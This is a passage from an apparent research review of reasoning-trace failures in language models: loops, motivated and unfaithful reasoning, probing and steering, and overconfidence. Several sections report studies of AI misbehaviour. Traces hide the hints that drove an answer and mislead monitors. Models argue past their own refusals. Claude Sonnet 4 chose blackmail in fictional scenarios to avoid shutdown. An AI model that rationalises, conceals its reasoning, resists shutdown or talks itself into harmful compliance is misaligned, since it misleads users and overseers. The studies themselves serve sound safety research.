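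Benchmark scores rose for both models, and the company attributes the gain entirely to the reduction in loops. Results at different temperatures support that explanation. Before the training, the models looped less and scored higher at higher temperatures. Afterwards, they scored best near greedy decoding and worse near temperature 1. For these two models, the earlier benefit of high temperature seems to have come mainly from avoiding loops rather than from exploring more solutions.

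Training for too long made the models worse and often created new loops, so Liquid AI stops when the alternatives are more probable than the rejected token in 35% of the examples. Other tokens may still start loops elsewhere, and a second round of training can help. We would expect such loops if Pipis and colleagues' first explanation is right. Lowering the probability of the easy step from 0.3 to below 0.14 ends that loop, but the model still can't tell which of the five useful steps is right, so greedy decoding will usually pick a wrong one.

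All these figures come from the developer and cover models of 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. They are good evidence that a small model can learn to stop looping with modest effort, but weaker evidence about large models, which are less prone to loops. Pipis and colleagues suggest addressing the cause by finding the points in a teacher's traces that the student has most trouble predicting, and adding short hints there so that the student can learn the step itself. They leave this to future work.

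## Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

A trace without loops or arithmetic mistakes can still be unreliable, because the model may have favored its conclusion before it wrote the first reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites models that are asked whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some lean toward the same answer both times and argue for it each time. If both answers are yes, at least one argument must be wrong.

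### Faithful traces and motivated traces

Motivated reasoning starts from a conclusion and argues for it, whereas reasoning is unfaithful when the trace doesn't reflect what drove the answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) treats these as independent faults, so a trace can have either, both or neither. Suppose a model is told to prefer long-term benefit and must choose between $100 today and $150 in a year.

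| | Trace reflects what drove the answer | Trace doesn't reflect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons decide the conclusion | Compares the two sums and picks $150 because it is larger | Picks $150 by a quick internal comparison, then writes out a different but sound argument |
| Conclusion decides the reasons | Leans toward $100, persuades itself that early money brings more long-term benefit, and relies on that argument | Picks $100 because a note in the prompt recommends it, and gives the same argument without mentioning the note |

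The bottom left case shows that faithfulness isn't enough, because a reader can learn from the trace exactly how the model reached its answer and still accept a bad argument.

Unfaithfulness and motivated reasoning also need different tests. To test faithfulness, researchers add a possible cause, such as a hint, and check whether the trace mentions it when the answer changes. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which models disclosed their use of a hint in fewer than 20% of samples. To test for motivated reasoning, researchers have to examine the argument itself, ideally by checking whether the model interprets the same principle differently when the model favors a different conclusion.

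Newer models can leave more of their reasoning out of their traces. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell from a trace what led to an answer, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning is more biased.

### Training a preference, then asking for the opposite

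Howe and Carroll used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, a preference for one kind of answer. They then added principles to its prompt that required the opposite.

In four of the five settings, the model had to choose between recommending an immediate reward and a larger one later, or between recommending a safe option and a risky one. The team trained separate models to favor each option. In the fifth, training rewarded the model for complying with requests it should have refused, and the principles required it to consider the user's intent and the risks.

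In each round, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and training favored the highest-scoring response over the lowest. In the settings with two options, the score was an outcome reward of 1 if the response recommended the preferred option and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for wrong formatting. Each setting had fewer than 240 training prompts and about 60 test prompts.

Over ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less, and in their traces they increasingly reinterpreted the principles to fit the choice they had been trained to make. In one example, the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward. It played down the value of waiting, writing in its trace, "I may not even need it in a year".

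A model trained to prefer safe options explained away an instruction to take risks, and one trained to prefer risky options explained away an instruction to be careful. Both started from the same model, so a general inability to understand one of the instructions can't account for these errors.

To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose with training in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 traces on the same scale. Gemini's rating matched the researcher's exactly on 27 traces and was within one point on 46, but on one trace the two ratings were at opposite ends of the scale.

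This is good agreement, but all 50 traces came from one round of one setting. The judge also saw the principles, and its ratings rose as the models obeyed them less, so it may have treated disobedience itself as a sign of bad reasoning. A stronger check would include traces in which the model breaks the principles through an honest mistake, to see whether the judge rates them lower.

A more serious weakness is that, in the four two-option settings, the prompt told the model to state what it thought was the correct answer before going through the principles. Once a model has stated the answer it was trained to prefer, the rest of the trace may reinforce that answer, and the model still has to write something about every principle. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes the whole response in one go and already has the principles in its prompt when it states its first answer.

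Their additional test answers the objection better. When they told the models to follow the principles without first stating a preference, the models obeyed more often on average, but in most settings obedience still fell as training continued. The order of the prompt therefore explains part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

Motivated traces increasingly misled a small monitoring model as training continued, though they rarely misled a larger one.

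Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once and tested only one model family. All the training data conflicted with the later principles, which would be unusual in commercial training, and Howe and Carroll leave open what would happen if only 5% of the data did. The tasks were easy enough to answer without a reasoning trace, so the results may not apply to problems that a model can solve only by working through them.

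### Predicting a choice before the trace begins

Three studies from 2026 looked for signs of a choice in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Researchers often score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

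Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models' decisions to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or to respond without one. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Probes applied just before the first reasoning token predicted the eventual decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.95 in three.

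Predictions became less accurate early in the trace but were nearly perfect by its end. The decision predicted before the trace matched the one predicted at its end more than 80% of the time. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting the more common of the two possible decisions would match at least half the time.

Cox and colleagues found similar results in five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained as reasoning models. The models wrote out some reasoning and then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. Probes predicted the answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles.

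In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tried to predict whether a hint would change a model's answer. They gave three small models, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They call a response motivated if the model switches to the hinted answer, resistant if it keeps a different answer, and aligned if it gives the hinted answer either way.

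The hint might be an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag marking one option as correct. Models switched answers most often in response to the earlier answer and least often in response to the tag. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to detect motivated reasoning before the model had written anything, using only cases where the trace did not mention the hint. The probes' AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82, well above chance but far from reliable.

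Mirtaheri and Belkin also checked when a probe could recover the hinted option from the model's activations. For Qwen3-8B on one benchmark, with an expert's suggestion as the hint, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell to near the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and returned to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. But probes could also recover the hint when the model rejected it, so recovering the hint doesn't show that it decided the answer.

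The label "motivated" is also questionable here. An expert's opinion is evidence, and changing an answer because of it can be reasonable, especially if the model was unsure. The trace is then at fault for leaving out the expert's opinion, which makes it unfaithful. Comparing the two answers can't show whether its argument was also distorted.

### Why a predictable answer can still depend on reasons

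An observer can often predict where careful reasoning will lead. If a prompt asks for tomorrow's weather and offers no tools, the model will not call one. A probe can predict this from the lack of tools, and a sound argument can reach the same conclusion from the same fact. Some of the tool-calling prompts offered no tools. Comparing the probe with a classifier given only the words of the prompt would show how much of the probe's success comes from obvious features of the question.

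A model may abandon an answer it has already formed when it encounters a good reason against it. Cox and colleagues tested this by altering reasoning that had led to correct answers. In one condition, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and in another, they changed it slightly so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives averages over their five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, reasoning reversed |
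|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points | 7% | 68% |
| Judging social behavior | 0.996 | −0.2 points | 1% | 18% |
| Judging sports sentences | 0.910 | 9.4 points | 24% | 36% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.748 | 9.7 points | 6% | 32% |

Anachronisms are the clearest case. The answer was almost perfectly predictable, and the models rarely needed the reasoning to give it, yet they changed it about two thirds of the time when the text argued for the opposite. Cox and colleagues describe such an answer as formed early but held defeasibly, meaning that contrary reasons can still overturn it. That is different from rationalization, in which the model would have explained the contrary reasons away. (Giving up a correct answer because of a faulty argument is a failure too, of course.)

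A probe's poor accuracy is also hard to interpret. On the logic puzzles, the probes predicted the models' answers poorly, but removing the reasoning changed only 6% of those answers, so the models could often reach the same answer without it. A simple probe may miss an answer that the model can already compute.

### Steering a model toward a different choice

A probe shows only a correlation. To test whether the activations it reads affect the choice, researchers can change them, a method called steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations just before reasoning in cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average for cases where it didn't. The difference is a vector v, which they added to the activations h in one layer while the model processed the prompt and wrote its response:

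$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of decisions.

| Model and benchmark | Changed to a tool call | Changed to no tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

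A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect wasn't due to disturbance in general. But the experiment doesn't show that the models had decided before reasoning, because the steering continued through every token of the trace. With reasoning off, the strongest steering changed only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions. The rates were higher with reasoning on, which suggests that steering worked partly by changing the trace, and that the trace did more than justify a choice already made.

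In one example, a user asked for a children's song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it acknowledged the same problem in its trace, then concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100.

Two other language models acted as judges, comparing the steered responses with the originals and sorting the changes into categories. The totals below, across models and benchmarks, cover changed decisions on which both judges agreed.

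| Main change in the response | Changed to a tool call | Changed to no tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, values or user intentions | 108 (67%) | 4 (5%) |
| Acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it | 48 (30%) | 0 |
| Wavered between actions | 4 (2%) | 32 (36%) |
| Hedged or reconsidered much more | 0 | 29 (33%) |
| Argued fluently for the new action | 1 (1%) | 23 (26%) |

Nearly all the responses that changed to a tool call contained a bad justification. This is partly due to the task. The model had originally decided against a tool on these prompts, often because none fitted or information was missing, so calling one almost requires inventing a value or dismissing an obstacle. Declining to call a tool requires neither, and invention was rare in those responses. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their descriptions.

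Cox and colleagues steered their five models in a similar way and examined cases where a correct answer became wrong. Some traces invented a premise, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and reasoned from it correctly. Others stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In a random sample of 200 traces, a judge model found both faults in 54%, only false premises in about 24%, and only an unsupported conclusion in 20%.

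Pushing the activations in random directions also changed many answers, though fewer than pushing along the probe's direction, so part of the effect of strong steering is general damage to the model's reasoning. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed that answer directly in cases where the stated reasons still supported the original one.

In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested, probes were less accurate than in the other models on every task except anachronisms. Steering had barely more effect than random pushes, even on anachronisms, where the probes' AUC was above 0.9. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answer depend more on its trace and less on its initial leaning.

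That is plausible, but the method may not suit this model. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique, and they successfully steered two other reasoning models. The failure with this one model is therefore weak evidence that training in reasoning protects against early commitment.

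### Arguing past a refusal

Motivated reasoning can also appear after harmless training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters that had become reasoning models through training on mathematics, science or programming. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of a set of harmful requests, and afterward they complied with 60% to 95%. In about 20% to 60% of these failures, the trace included an argument for complying, often based on a harmless purpose not stated in the request.

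The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the traces with such arguments, the model recognized the problem before giving reasons to disregard it. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the reasoning models correctly classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

To test whether the arguments mattered, Yong and Bach had one model regenerate the sentences that excused compliance until they no longer excused it. The original sentences raised an internal measure of willingness to comply and lowered a measure of perceived harm, while the replacements barely changed either. But the willingness measure was already high before the model wrote any reasoning, so the arguments may have strengthened a tendency that the training had created. They also can't explain the many failures in which no such argument appeared.

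Yong and Bach repaired most of the damage by retraining this model with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science questions.

In about 37% of its safe responses, the retrained model still argued for complying in its trace, then refused. The training had corrected the model's decisions more than its reasoning, and those traces are a poor guide to why it refused.

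### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared training on good actions alone with training on good actions and the reasons for them. Claude Sonnet 4 acted on its own in fictional scenarios where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases on average.

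The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which it behaved well. For another version of the training set, they told the model that generated the responses to consider its values carefully, then removed these instructions before training. The resulting responses also avoided the bad action but discussed the ethical reasons more often.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
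|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Both training sets showed the model acting well, so the large difference between 15% and 3% shows that the content of a good response matters beyond the action taken. But explanation alone may not have caused the difference, because the most effective instructions changed both the amount of explanation and the values expressed in the responses. They also told the model to oppose deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people.

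The result from the advice data is more impressive because the data was so unlike the test: a user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice. Training on these conversations also gave the best overall result for misaligned behavior in a separate, broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model, the rate of misaligned actions rose to 19%.

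Explanations should help partly because an action alone can fit many principles. A model that declines to blackmail someone might be following a rule about blackmail, a concern for the person, or a habit of avoiding anything that looks like a test. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first learned from documents describing different principles. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by combining documents about Claude's principles with stories about well-behaved AI.

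These results are only indirect evidence about motivated reasoning. The team turned extended thinking off in the training data for the comparison in the table, so "reasons" there means the explanation shown to the user, and the tests measured actions. A model could learn both to act well and to explain itself well without its explanation deciding what it does. To find out, researchers would have to change the relevant considerations and see whether the action changes with them. (Rewarding the trace directly is a different approach, and it may teach a model to hide bad reasoning.)

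The published excerpts show a change in how the model argues. In a typical trace before the training, the model acknowledged that using a man's secret could count as blackmail, then set this aside because shutdown would prevent it from pursuing its goal. In the trace after training on the advice data, it considered five options, rejected blackmail and accepted the shutdown. This is the desired kind of improvement, but two selected excerpts aren't enough to establish how common it is.

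In December 2026, Lindsey gave a more pessimistic assessment when writing about the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The May results already show signs of this. Training directly on scenarios like the test lowered the measured rate without reducing misalignment in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, and models trained on the principles still described their own beliefs differently from Claude's. The advice data shows that training on reasons can carry over to an unfamiliar setting, but it is a favorable example from experiments on older models, and Lindsey's assessment suggests that such success is far from routine.

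## Beliefs that harden and confidence that outruns accuracy

A model can start with no preferred conclusion and still become too sure of the one it reaches. Its confidence may grow as it argues for a tentative answer, even when it has found no new evidence. Several studies report that this happens as reasoning gets longer, but others find that reasoning models judge their own answers more accurately than ordinary models do.

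### Measuring overconfidence

To measure calibration, researchers have a model state its confidence in each answer, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average mismatch, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\,\big|$$

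M is the number of bins, n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and n is the total number of answers. A simpler measure, the overconfidence gap, is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +30 points |
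| 60% | 5 | 4 | 80% | −20 points |
| All (mean 75%) | 10 | 7 | 70% | +5 points |

The overconfidence gap is only 5 points because overconfidence in one bin offsets underconfidence in the other. The ECE averages the absolute errors, so they don't cancel, and it comes to 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 points. For the same reason, the ECE can never be smaller than the gap on the same answers.

A model that gave 70% confidence for every answer would have an ECE of zero here, but its confidence would not help identify which answers were right. AUC, the measure used earlier for probes, captures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It would be 0.5 for the constant model, since ties count half, and is 0.38 for the model in the table, which tends to assign higher confidence to its wrong answers.

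The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

### The Martingale Score

All these measures need an answer key, but *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that doesn't. It relies on the idea that a rational reasoner can't predict which way further thought will move its beliefs. Someone who is 80% sure of a claim, and expects to be 90% sure after an hour's thought, already has reason to be 90% sure. Beliefs that start at 80% should therefore still average 80% later, with rises balancing falls. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

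To test for it, the team fits a straight line that predicts the change in belief, Δb, from the starting belief, b. The Martingale Score is the slope of that line:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \overline{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \overline{b})^2}$$

If the expected change is zero at every starting belief, Δb and b·Δb both average zero, so the covariance of b and Δb is zero and so is the slope. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If a belief of 0.2 moves to 0.1 and one of 0.8 moves to 0.9, the changes are −0.1 and +0.1, and the slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

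The team tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question: questions from forecasting sites, questions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite arguments against their opinions, and questions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and gave a probability after every step.

With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, a belief of 0.9 gains about 0.08 more per step than a belief of 0.1. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others. When two copies of a model debated forecasts from opposite sides, none of the 18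 scores was distinguishable from zero.

Forecasts also tended to be worse where the entrenchment score was further from zero. Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The models did slightly better than that when the entrenchment score was near 0, and worse when it was 0.04. This correlation is across combinations of model and prompt that also differ in other ways, so it can't show that entrenchment caused the errors.

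### How the score can mislead

A positive score can also come from starting beliefs that were too cautious. In the example above, suppose that 90% of the claims first rated 0.8 turn out to be true, and 10% of those first rated 0.2. The final beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 are then perfectly calibrated, and only the first estimates were off. GPT-4o had to give its first number before it saw any reasoning, so a cautious answer would be natural. He and colleagues also found that beliefs moved slightly toward the truth on average. Comparing final beliefs with outcomes would separate good corrections from entrenchment, but this is impossible for opinions without a right answer, which had the highest scores.

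Random errors in the first number have the opposite effect. If the judge rates a belief too high at first and correctly later, the belief seems to have started high and fallen, which lowers the slope. The true tendency could therefore be stronger than the measured one.

A score of zero doesn't prove rationality either, because a model that never changed its mind would get exactly that.

Another problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score partly measures how well a model's reasoning persuades the judge. Two people who each rated about 20 problems agreed with GPT-4o fairly well (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), which shows that the ratings are reproducible but not that they match anything inside the model.

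The team also told models to argue only for their existing belief, which should raise the score. This prompt doubled the average score in forecasting, from 0.031 to 0.062, while a prompt to think critically lowered it to 0.018. But for paper decisions, the one-sided prompt produced negative scores in three of the six models, the only negative scores among the 54. The score is therefore a more credible measure of entrenchment in forecasting than elsewhere.

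*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured a model's starting beliefs without a judge, using the probability the model gave each answer option before reasoning. The study tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models. On common-sense questions, Mistral-7B usually kept an answer it had strongly favored at the start, whether right or wrong. In those cases, its reasoning was shorter and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options.

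Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or interpret evidence so that it supports an existing belief, would explain this pattern. But a strong belief should survive more often than a weak one even without bias, so survival alone isn't evidence of it. The lack of reasons against the other options is better evidence, though this could also happen without bias if those options were plainly wrong.

### Does longer reasoning inflate confidence?

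*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested models on 300 statements from the reports of the United Nations climate panel, which label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. The models had to guess the hidden labels. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the experts' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. On a second set, where experts had rated the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

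The result shows that some reasoning made the model overrate the strength of scientific evidence, which could mislead a user as badly as overconfidence in the sense defined above. It doesn't show that kind of overconfidence, because the model guessed how sure the experts were and never stated how sure it was of its own guess. It could have guessed "very high" while doubting that guess.

The study is weaker evidence about long reasoning. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the largest budget, 24,576 tokens. The decline came at budgets of a few hundred tokens, where another study found that Gemini 2.5 models often couldn't finish their reasoning. The task may also need little reasoning. A short program written by OpenAI's o3, which labeled statements by words such as "suggest" or "very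 likely", got 40.7% right.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. It also varied the amount of reasoning for two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5% between low and high effort. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more.

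Their main conclusion, that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, is based largely on questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude.

Selecting only questions that a well-calibrated model gets wrong with both short and long reasoning can make it look overconfident. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with short reasoning and states 50% confidence in every answer. With long reasoning, it gets 30 more right and states 80% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated both times. But on the 20 questions it gets wrong both times, its confidence rises from 50% to 80%, so the measured calibration error rises by 30 points. The SimpleQA result is better evidence because it includes all the questions.

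When Mei and colleagues gave a reasoning trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to find flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but got worse for Claude.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes a mechanism for rising overconfidence. In this account, the opening of a trace commits the model to a hypothesis, and each later step is more likely to agree with it than to contradict it. The growing agreement raises the model's confidence. If the model never revises its first hypothesis, its confidence must rise while its accuracy stays the same. This result follows directly from the assumption of no revision, and the paper acknowledges that real models do revise their hypotheses.

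Their experiment suggests the opposite. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, 47 trick questions and told it to use one of four levels of reasoning, starting with none. From the lowest level to the highest, accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, while mean confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore roughly halved, from 49 to 25 percentage points.

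The claim of drift rests on the ECE, which the paper reports as 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with a little reasoning and 0.015 with the most. These figures can't come from the same answers as the gaps, since the ECE for a set of answers is never smaller than the gap. They also rise and then fall, whereas the paper defines drift as a fall followed by a rise. Only 42% of the responses were usable, which could bias the results if models failed to state a number more often when they were uncertain.

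### Inventing support for a guess

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) measured confidence more crudely, by whether a model answered at all. They asked 14 reasoning models factual questions without access to search, and told most of them to say "I don't know" unless they were sure.

More reasoning rarely made the models more accurate, but it often made them more likely to answer. On SimpleQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of all questions answered wrongly by 25 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, by more than 15 for GPT-5 mini, and by 9 for GPT-5. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95% of the questions it newly got wrong.

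An example from gpt-oss-20b shows how this can happen. The model had to give the year a researcher received an honor from an AI association. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", then wrote about checking the man's CV and recalling the association's online list, although it had access to neither. It ended "fairly sure" of 2005, which was wrong.

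Zhao and colleagues see confirmation bias in such traces and report that wrong answers appear earlier with more reasoning effort. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 17% of the way through the trace, down from 46%. This doesn't show earlier commitment, because the traces were also more than eight times as long on average. If those with wrong answers grew by the same factor, the wrong answer appeared after about three times as many tokens as before. Far more text then followed it, in which the wrong answer recurred more often, frequently with invented details.

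Two models instead gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA when they reasoned longer. The share of questions answered wrongly fell by over 12 percentage points for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini. On about nine in ten of the questions they no longer got wrong, the models declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Extra reasoning about a fact can thus make a model more or less likely to answer, while hardly changing which facts it can recall.

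### Evidence that reasoning improves calibration

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning models built from the same base models. Each model rated its confidence in each answer on a ten-level scale, across six sets of questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The three exceptions involved only AUC.

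At least six of these comparisons are doubtful because the published results for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical on every benchmark, probably due to a copying error. Leaving out one of the two models still gives 27 of 30.

Higher accuracy alone can lower the ECE, since a model that always states 90% becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right. Two sets of factual questions in the study help rule out this explanation, because reasoning changed accuracy much less on them. On TriviaQA, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right 72.7% of the time and had an ECE of 4.2 points, while its ordinary counterpart was right 71.8% of the time and had an ECE of 12.9 points. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its counterpart even though it was 7 points less accurate.

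Yoon and colleagues also cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. Reasoning models generally became better calibrated as the trace went on, while ordinary models showed no steady trend or got worse.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the team removed one feature at a time from the distilled model's traces and had the model answer again.

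| Version of the trace | Accuracy, TriviaQA | ECE, TriviaQA | Accuracy, NonambigQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 4.2 | 49.1% | 19.5 |
| No discussion of confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 | 49.4% | 18.7 |
| No phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 50.0% | 26.2 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 50.0% | 34.1 |
| No trace at all | 69.7% | 15.0 | 45.7% | 35.9 |

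When GPT-4.1 edited the alternatives and changes of direction out of the model's reasoning, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning, although its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers found that more than 90% of a sample of edits met their criteria, so the missing alternatives probably caused the worse calibration.

Showing ordinary models three examples of exploratory reasoning also improved their calibration. GLM-4's expected calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 points. But making reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve their calibration. Even the better-calibrated models rarely stated confidence below 55%, so they were clearly overconfident on NonambigQA, where they got only about half the questions right.

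### Giving up a conclusion when an exception appears

A more direct test of hardened beliefs is to give a model new information that overturns its conclusion. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) does this in generated conversations that use invented words, so that models can't rely on memorized facts. In the part on default reasoning, a model might read that things of one kind normally have a certain property, and then that one of them is an exception. A program works out the correct conclusion after each update.

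The study took cases where the model had answered "yes" and compared its accuracy after updates that supported that answer with its accuracy after updates that defeated it. A second part tested inheritance, where a property passes from a category to its members unless something blocks it.

| Model | Difference, default reasoning | Difference, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 94 points | 25 points |
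| GPT-5-mini, reasoning on | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 1 point | 7 points |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning off | 9 points | 25 points |

Turning on reasoning mode nearly removed the difference for Qwen3-32B. Both results come from the same network, so differences between models can't explain the improvement. Across models, however, reasoning mode was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well on default reasoning. Gemma-4-31B did fairly well without it, and GPT-5-mini did badly with it.

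GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95% of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right new answer after only 20% of them. Sadhu and colleagues take this to mean that the model understood the evidence but failed to act on it. The model may also have treated an exception as a reason for doubt, whereas the benchmark counts it as decisive.

The difference could reflect a tendency to answer "yes" as well as confirmation bias, because both kinds of update start from "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would get every supporting update right and every defeating one wrong. Testing supporting evidence when the model's current answer is "no" would separate the two explanations. The order of the questions also matters. Gemma-4-MoE, another model without reasoning, showed no difference on default reasoning in the original order, but a 26-point difference when the team asked about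 the effect of each update before asking for the conclusion. Qwen3-32B's good result with reasoning on comes from the original order.

### Why the results differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason with models that don't, and followed traces to their natural end. The studies that found harm mostly compared different amounts of reasoning within the same model. Reasoning may improve calibration until the point where a model would normally stop, and add little or nothing after that, which fits the result from adding "Wait".

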